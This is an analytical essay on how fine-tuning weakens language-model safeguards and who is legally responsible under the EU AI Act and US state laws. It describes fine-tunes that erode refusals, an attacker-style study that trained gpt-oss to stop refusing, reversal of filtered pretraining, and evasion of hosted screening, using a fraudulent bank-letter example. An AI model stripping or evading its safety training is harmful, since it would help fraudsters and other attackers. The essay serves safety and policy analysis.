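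Most of these fine-tunes used only 1,600 examples, so a change that matters for safety can take very little computing power. Yet EU guidance uses computing power to decide when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties.

A fine-tuned model might refuse less because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two, so Cao and colleagues built a probe for each original model, a simple statistical test that uses the model's internal states to classify requests as harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version. At the last step before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal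 had weakened, compared with 87% where it had held.

The models still had the information they needed to refuse, but it had less effect when they began to answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into refusal. If that's right, a repair may only have to restore that mechanism, without reteaching the model what is harmful. These findings need some caution because a probe shows what information a model contains, not what it uses, and the largest model Cao and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

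In the bank-letter case, training on bank correspondence made the model better at imitating a bank and may also have made it less likely to refuse requests. A refusal test might detect only the second change. A request for a letter about a customer's new account doesn't look harmful, so the original model might also have written the letter, but less convincingly.

### Who can check a fine-tune

When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can screen the training examples, test the result and monitor its use. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure service, stops the job if it finds content above a set severity level, and tests the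 finished model before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI also screens training files. In a forum post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. This is frustrating for honest customers, but the screen would be easier to beat if anyone could test files against it first. Screening can still miss harmful data, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warned and research in 2026 has confirmed.

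The tests after training also cover only what the host has chosen to look for. OpenAI's 13 categories don't include fraud or impersonation. The closest is advice on committing illegal acts, and a polite letter that pretends to be from a bank contains no such advice. The fine-tuned model in the example could pass in every category and still write the letters. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, but that mainly helps a firm that already knows its product will imitate banks.

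The developer can't run any of these checks on a model fine-tuned from downloaded weights. A careful firm can run similar tests itself, but a careless one can skip them, and a malicious one can use them to confirm that the safeguards are gone.

OpenAI is closing its hosted fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Some of these customers will find another host, but others will probably download open weights, and then nobody will screen their fine-tunes unless they do it themselves.

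### The gpt-oss study

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to estimate what fine-tuners could do with them before releasing them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker trained it further. The paper notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused harmful requests, which doesn't cover a version that an attacker has altered.

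OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal methods to train gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far below the High threshold for it. They also trained a version to stop refusing unsafe requests. It refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

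The biology results varied by test. The released model scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. The altered model stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The researchers also compared it with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. The two performed about equally on further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

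OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often only slightly, and it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. On most tests, at least one of the existing models scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't given the other models the extra training it gave the altered gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

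Training for cyberattacks made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from the hacking itself.

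OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited.

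The decision therefore rested on both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases, reasoning that it could do little about an open model after publishing it. That seems backwards, because a developer that can't undo a mistake has more reason to worry about the total danger, whatever its rivals have published. Wallace and colleagues also say that absolute risk matters, because risk builds up over successive releases, as described earlier.

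METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't tell METR what they were. Not knowing the thresholds weakens the comparison with o3. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold, so a slightly weaker model might also be close, and outsiders can't tell how close.

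METR also pointed out that the study did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the new version, which others could then misuse.

The study is still far more informative than a refusal test because it measured the model an attacker would use. Like OpenAI's framework, though, it leaves out ordinary fraud.

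### Why the ceiling can rise

OpenAI's result estimated the highest capability anyone could get from gpt-oss in August 2025. That maximum can rise even though the released weights stay the same, because what a model can do also depends on training methods, data and the software that connects it to tools. Suppose a model is dangerous at 50 points on some test and the best fine-tune in 2025 scores 44. If better tools add 4 points every six months, a model built from the same released weights will pass the threshold within a year.

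Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated how capable fine-tuning could make the model. Their training sets were small and left gaps, their software was simple, and they didn't try adding back the material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The cyber results seem especially likely to become outdated, because better software around a model may partly make up for failures caused by poor time management or clumsy tool use.

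The comparison with other models also goes out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Attackers in 2026 have much better open models than gpt-oss, so the risk it adds beyond those models has probably fallen, even if fine-tuning can now make it more capable. That doesn't mean the risk from open models in general has fallen, since the newer ones are more capable.

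A developer should publish a model's weights only if the model scores far enough below the threshold on release day to allow for future improvements and for errors in the developer's own measurements.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model and teaches the model not to share it. A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing documents on the topic before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A keyword list flagged documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. A milder one used a second program to identify harmless flagged documents and keep them in the final stage of training. Filtering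 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps.

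Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles how a finished model processes dangerous topics. The first result may be the study's most useful one for a firm that means no harm, because a model can't accidentally reveal something it never learned.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking reduced this risk, but no defence withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real danger, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

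They concede that 300 million tokens is not much, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run thousands. They think the real obstacle is getting good data. The benchmark and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. Together, the two estimates mean that filtering protects a model only while suitable data is scarce.

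Maiwald and colleagues found less protection in their own experiments. They removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with up to 3 billion parameters. As they had hoped, the filter reduced the larger models' performance on viruses more, but further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost only about $80 even for the largest model. Filtering doesn't help much when a fine-tuner can replace the removed material with ordinary scientific data.

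Developers can filter training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Reversing the token filter took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading method of erasing knowledge from a finished model. The benefit grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

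Partly filtering the training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Other researchers want to use the dangerous documents rather than discard them. *DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can use them during pretraining to make a model harder to retrain on the topic. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can delete that part before a public release and keep the complete version for vetted users.

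Filtering training data would do little to prevent fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can't suppress general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but a model trained without business letters would be useless as a writing assistant.

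### What evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released version is safe | Tests of the exact model and safeguards that users will get, including attempts to get round them | Anything that happens after someone changes the weights |
| Ordinary fine-tunes are safe | Tests of many harmless fine-tunes, using the kinds of data customers use and several random seeds, with the worst results reported alongside the average | Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards |
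| The worst reachable fine-tune is safe | Determined attempts to make the model dangerous, with a stated attacker budget, published thresholds, outside review and a margin for better tools | Harms too small to reach the threshold, and attackers with more resources than the tests assumed |

If a model runs only on the developer's servers and customers can't fine-tune it, evidence about the released version may be enough to support a safety claim, provided nobody steals the weights. A developer that sells fine-tuning, or publishes weights for businesses to adapt, should also test ordinary fine-tunes. For the models Cao and colleagues studied, a general claim that harmless fine-tuning preserves refusals would have been false about 60% of the time. A narrower claim, for example that refusals usually survive training on maths problems, would have been more accurate and more useful to a customer.

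A developer who has shown the worst fine-tune to be safe usually still needs to test ordinary ones, because the two safety claims are about different harms. OpenAI presented evidence that even a hostile fine-tune of gpt-oss fell short of its threshold for catastrophe. A company that fine-tunes the model for customer service needs to know whether its version will still refuse to help a fraudster, and the worst-case study doesn't show this.

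When someone fine-tunes a model from downloaded weights, only they are sure to have the version that needs testing. The developer can help by publishing refusal tests that others can rerun, along with the kinds of training data that weakened refusals in its own trials. The fine-tuner can then run the tests before and after training and give both sets of results to the company building the product. If the model complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 40% after, the company would know that it needed its own filters before selling the product.

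## When does the law treat a fine-tuner or deployer as the responsible provider?

The firm that fine-tuned the model on bank correspondence could probably skip those refusal tests without breaching the EU AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "providers". A firm further down the supply chain usually becomes a provider by giving an AI system a sensitive new purpose or by retraining a model with an enormous amount of computing power. A small fine-tune that happens to weaken a model's refusals does neither. California and New York also use computing power to decide who counts as a developer, but they add it up differently, so a fine-tuner can be responsible in one place and not in another.

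### Models, systems and their providers

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone builds a product, such as the writing assistant, around it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the model and the system can have different providers, and duties may apply at both levels.

| Role under the Act | In the bank-letter case | Main duties | Duties apply from |
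|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The developer | Document the model for regulators, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The developer, if its model is among the most advanced | All of the above, plus test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft | The same dates |
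| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | The company selling the assistant, if the assistant is high-risk | Manage risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | A business using the assistant, if the assistant is high-risk | Follow the provider's instructions, have people oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | The same dates as for the system's provider |

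Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

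The rules for models are already in force, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, seek a recall and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office has also opened a channel for downstream firms to report problems.

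A tool for drafting business letters isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but marketing it too broadly could make it high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. The company selling the tool would therefore be wise to state in its instructions and advertising that the tool isn't meant for uses such as screening job applicants.

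Some duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The company must mark the assistant's output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, but the mark is lost when the subscriber prints his letters. A business that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. That duty doesn't cover a letter to one pensioner, so nobody has to tell her that a machine wrote it.

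### How Article 25 moves responsibility

Under the official consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although the two firms can divide the duties differently by contract.
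- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards. The agency might retrain the tool on its own past hiring decisions.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer might set up the writing assistant to rank job applicants.

None of these requires much computing power. The employer could turn the assistant into a high-risk system by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, without changing the model.

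The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after a system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's purpose or its compliance with the rules. If the agency's retraining made the CV tool less accurate for some groups of applicants, the agency would probably become the tool's provider. Ordinary updates are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change and notes that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

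When responsibility moves, the first provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The omnibus specifies that, where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. Breaching these duties can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

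The first provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the documentation could therefore keep a general product out of the high-risk category and leave an employer that ignores the restriction without documents or technical help. This is fair to a company that never wanted its writing assistant to rank job applicants. But nearly every cautious provider has a reason to include such a sentence, so the duty to help may seldom apply when someone repurposes a system.

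The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model or components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. If the writing assistant were high-risk, this rule would oblige the bank-letter fine-tuner to explain what it had done to the model. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. This could be awkward for a company that downloads published weights, because it may never have spoken to the developer. Perhaps the model's licence could serve as the agreement, but most licences provide for little technical help.

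### How a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a model

Article 25 covers AI systems, and the Act has no equivalent article for models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't address who is responsible for compliance after someone fine-tunes a model. The European Commission filled this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

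Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it makes a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission added an indicative criterion, under which the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

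A modifier often won't know how much computing power the developer used. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a fixed threshold instead:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk.
- For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose at all.

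A modifier that the law treats as the provider of an ordinary model has limited duties. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

The rule is much stricter if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties in Article 55, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The modifier can't meet these duties just by adding to the developer's documentation.

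These thresholds apply only when someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf changes the model. When the developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its life, however little computing power the developer used. The developer of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout its life. If it trained the model on bank letters, it would have to consider whether this had changed the systemic risk, but an outside firm doing the same training would not.

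An outside firm that fine-tunes a model through an API may not be the modifier. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. A fine-tuner that downloads the weights controls its copy, but a customer that uploads training examples to the developer's servers never holds the weights. The developer might then count as the modifier, and the fine-tune as part of its own model. That would give the developer a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to screen training files and test the results.

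### Ten million tokens against a threshold of 10²⁵

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose the developer trained a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵, so a fine-tuner becomes the provider if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

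The bank-letter firm trains the model on 10⁷ tokens, or about 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 1.7 million times below the threshold. The firm would need about 33 billion letters to reach it. If the developer kept its computing figures secret, the lower fallback threshold would apply, but the firm would still be more than 500,000 times below it. Yet Qi and colleagues overrode many of a model's safeguards with only ten examples in the experiments described earlier.

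The formula also explains why the Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number. If a fine-tuner trains all the model's parameters, the parameter count cancels out, and the threshold is about a third as many tokens as the developer used. Under a fixed number of operations, someone fine-tuning a large model would have reached the threshold with less data than someone fine-tuning a small one.

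Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original training compute has odd results for the largest models. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, an outside firm could use 9 × 10²⁵ to modify it and stay below the threshold. That is nine times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk.

### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold in 2025. It described the threshold as primarily forward-looking, because modifiers may use more computing power in future. In a separate Q&A, the Commission explains that it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. Thousands of small firms fine-tune models for routine, harmless purposes, and few of them could carry out a systemic-risk assessment.

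The guidelines also tie the threshold to the duties that come with crossing it. A modification this large probably uses a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the training summary. It probably also changes the model enough that firms building on it need new documentation. For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

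The Commission uses computing power as a single measure of new data, new abilities and new risk. This is sensible for the copyright duties, because computing power rises with the amount of data, but it is a much worse measure of risk, which is the least likely of the three to rise with it. A fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals without teaching it anything new, so the change in risk may have little to do with the amount of training.

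A firm's lawyers would reasonably tell it that a modification below the one-third threshold would not make it a provider. The Commission's questions and answers present that figure as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines describe exceptions in both directions to the computing criterion for what counts as a general-purpose model, but none for modifiers. A regulator could still treat the one-third criterion as only indicative, which fits the wording of the test. It could then call a fine-tuner a provider for stripping the safeguards from a very capable model, since this might significantly change the model's systemic risk despite using a tiny amount of computing power.

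Regulators could use a behavioural test instead. A fine-tuner would run a standard set of harmful requests before and after training, and take on extra duties if the model complied with many more of them afterwards. This would detect weakened safeguards, but the results can vary by chance, as Cao and colleagues found, and someone who removed safeguards on purpose would be unlikely to report the score. The Commission has said it may eventually use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose, so it might consider using them to assess modifications as well.

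A lighter duty for everyone seems more promising. A commercial fine-tuner below the threshold could be required to tell its customers what kind of data it used, which safety tests it ran and what the results were. At present, the company selling the writing assistant is entitled to documentation of the developer's original model, but the Act gives it no right to information about the fine-tune unless its product is high-risk or the fine-tuner has crossed the threshold. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes model providers' existing duties as manageable. If that is right, a small firm should be able to manage a one-page version.

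The omnibus also takes another approach. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, divides responsibility without reference to computing power. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and it hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material.

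Under this rule, a provider can't escape responsibility by blaming a user whose misbehaviour was foreseeable and easy. Under a similar rule for fraud, responsibility would depend on whether the writing assistant made it easy to impersonate a bank and whether the company had done anything about it. That rule would be harder to enforce, because a fraudulent bank letter can look just like a real one, whereas the banned images are mostly recognisable. The ban also doesn't define a "significant technical modification", which leaves a difficult question for fine-tuners, because a cheap fine-tune might be trivial for an expert and impossible for most users.

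### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

The one-third criterion appears to be unchanged. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the text's date as 18 July 2025, although Mayer Brown's update gives dates in 2026. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and could then amend or withdraw them.

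The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the Act's computing thresholds, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ figure for systemic risk, the fallback threshold for modifiers would also rise, because the guidelines set it at a third of that figure.

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has also said in answers to questions that responsibility for a model modified by another firm can depend on how much that firm changed it and on the firm's operational control over the resulting system. The 2025 guidelines mention control only in a footnote. If the AI Office gives control more weight, it will matter more whether a firm fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers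 or fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

### When the original developer stays out of Europe

A company can become a model's provider without doing any training. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies its model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a writing assistant and sells the assistant in France. The developer normally becomes the model's provider under the Act as soon as the assistant goes on sale there, even if the developer has never dealt with a European customer.

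The developer can prevent this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" any use of its model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU market. If the company sells the assistant in France anyway, the Commission considers the company to be the provider of the model. The company would then have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise data it has probably never seen. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to assess that risk.

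The company could hardly meet these duties without the developer's help, so in practice the rule discourages it from using the model in Europe. That is reasonable if the company knew about the exclusion, and the rule also prevents cases where nobody is the provider. But it assigns duties to the firm that is easiest to reach, which may know almost nothing about how the model works. It also protects the developer if its exclusion is clear enough, even when anyone can still download the weights.

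### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

If a modification of more than a third is too large for the original developer to foresee, the developer should presumably consider smaller ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly follows that logic. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a straightforward way for a developer to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

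When signatories to the Code assess systemic risk, they must consider how they will release and distribute the model, how many businesses and end users it may reach, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Their tests should draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. The Code also requires safeguards that withstand hostile pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. After release, signatories must monitor how people use the model and give outside evaluators access to it.

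A developer that planned to publish a model's weights would therefore need something like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. The Code doesn't require developers to test every customer's version, and it places no duties on fine-tuners.

The Code also deals mainly with large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a few hundred frauds against pensioners would be unlikely to qualify. A developer could follow the Code without ever checking whether fine-tuning on business letters makes its model more likely to impersonate a bank.

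The Code is more precise about who is responsible inside each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a signatory to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This helps with the problem of many hands within a company, because a regulator can find out who was supposed to be managing a risk. The commitment does not cover the fine-tuner or the company selling the assistant.

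Developers that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. According to the guidelines, non-signatories must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

### Where the open-source exemption ends

Under the Act, providers of some open models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for firms that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about either.

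To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies to buy a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. The developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. It can't charge for the model, but it can sell optional support.

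The exemption for open models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk. Lawmakers exempted developers of open models from some paperwork to encourage research and innovation, and because they assumed that a published model is already fairly transparent. But transparency doesn't make a model less able to help someone build a weapon. The developer of an open model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, and must carry out the most important of them before release, while it can still decide to keep the weights private.

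A firm that modifies an open model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original can be exempt from most of the documentation duties if the original had no systemic risk and the firm publishes the result under a free licence. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm gets no exemption and takes on the full set of duties. A firm that uses less than a third isn't a model provider in either case, so the exemption doesn't affect it.

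### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates only the developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

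A fine-tuner doesn't become a frontier developer just by adapting a frontier model. The law defines a developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ test. Most naturally read, this means the fine-tuner must have used that much itself. On that reading, a firm that uses 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to adapt someone else's model has no duties under the law, however the fine-tuning changes the model's refusals.

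New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability at a small fraction of the cost, so a law that counts only the new model's training can miss a capable model. The EU guidelines have this weakness because they let a developer leave out the computing power used to train the older model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

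Neither law has a counterpart to Article 25. An employer that used a chatbot to rank job applicants might have duties under other state laws, but it wouldn't become a frontier developer.

Under an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of the new version. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

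The three approaches can lead to different results for the same fine-tune. This table uses invented figures and assumes that costs meet SB 1047's tests wherever the number of operations does.

| Original model and fine-tune | EU guidelines | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned with 6 × 10¹⁸ | Fine-tuner is not a provider | Fine-tuner is not a frontier developer | Not a developer; the original model is too small to be covered |
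| 7 × 10²⁵, fine-tuned with 4 × 10²⁵ | Provider, because it used 57% of the original amount | Not a frontier developer, though the combined total exceeds 10²⁶ | Not a developer; the original model is too small to be covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶, fine-tuned with 4 × 10²⁵ | Not a provider, because it used 20% | Not a frontier developer | Developer |

In the second case, SB 53 may leave nobody responsible. The original developer and the fine-tuner each used too little computing power to count as a frontier developer, although their combined total exceeds the threshold. If one company had done all the training, the law would have covered it.

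SB 1047 also had a rule for fine-tunes below its threshold, which neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines copied. It treated them as derivatives of the original model and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The original developer would have remained partly responsible for a small fine-tune that removed safeguards. This would have given developers a strong reason to make safeguards hard to remove, but it alarmed those who published weights, because they would have had to answer for changes made by strangers.

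In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the laws that followed. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check and spare small firms a lot of work, but every one of them is at least several hundred thousand times higher than the computing power used for the bank-letter fine-tune.

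## Who answers for an open-weight model after release?

The vetoed Californian bill would have kept a developer partly responsible for what others did with the weights it published. Later state laws do not do this, and the most important EU duties for open-weight models apply before release. Much therefore depends on what a developer decides before it publishes the weights.

### What publication ends

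On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four download sites and seven companies that serve the model through an API, and reports that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers. Another company, Unsloth, distributes compressed copies that need less memory, under the title *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

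Meta can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight models, or make anyone install a repaired version. But before release, a developer chooses the training data, how to test the model, when to release it and under what licence. Developers have made these choices differently in recent releases.

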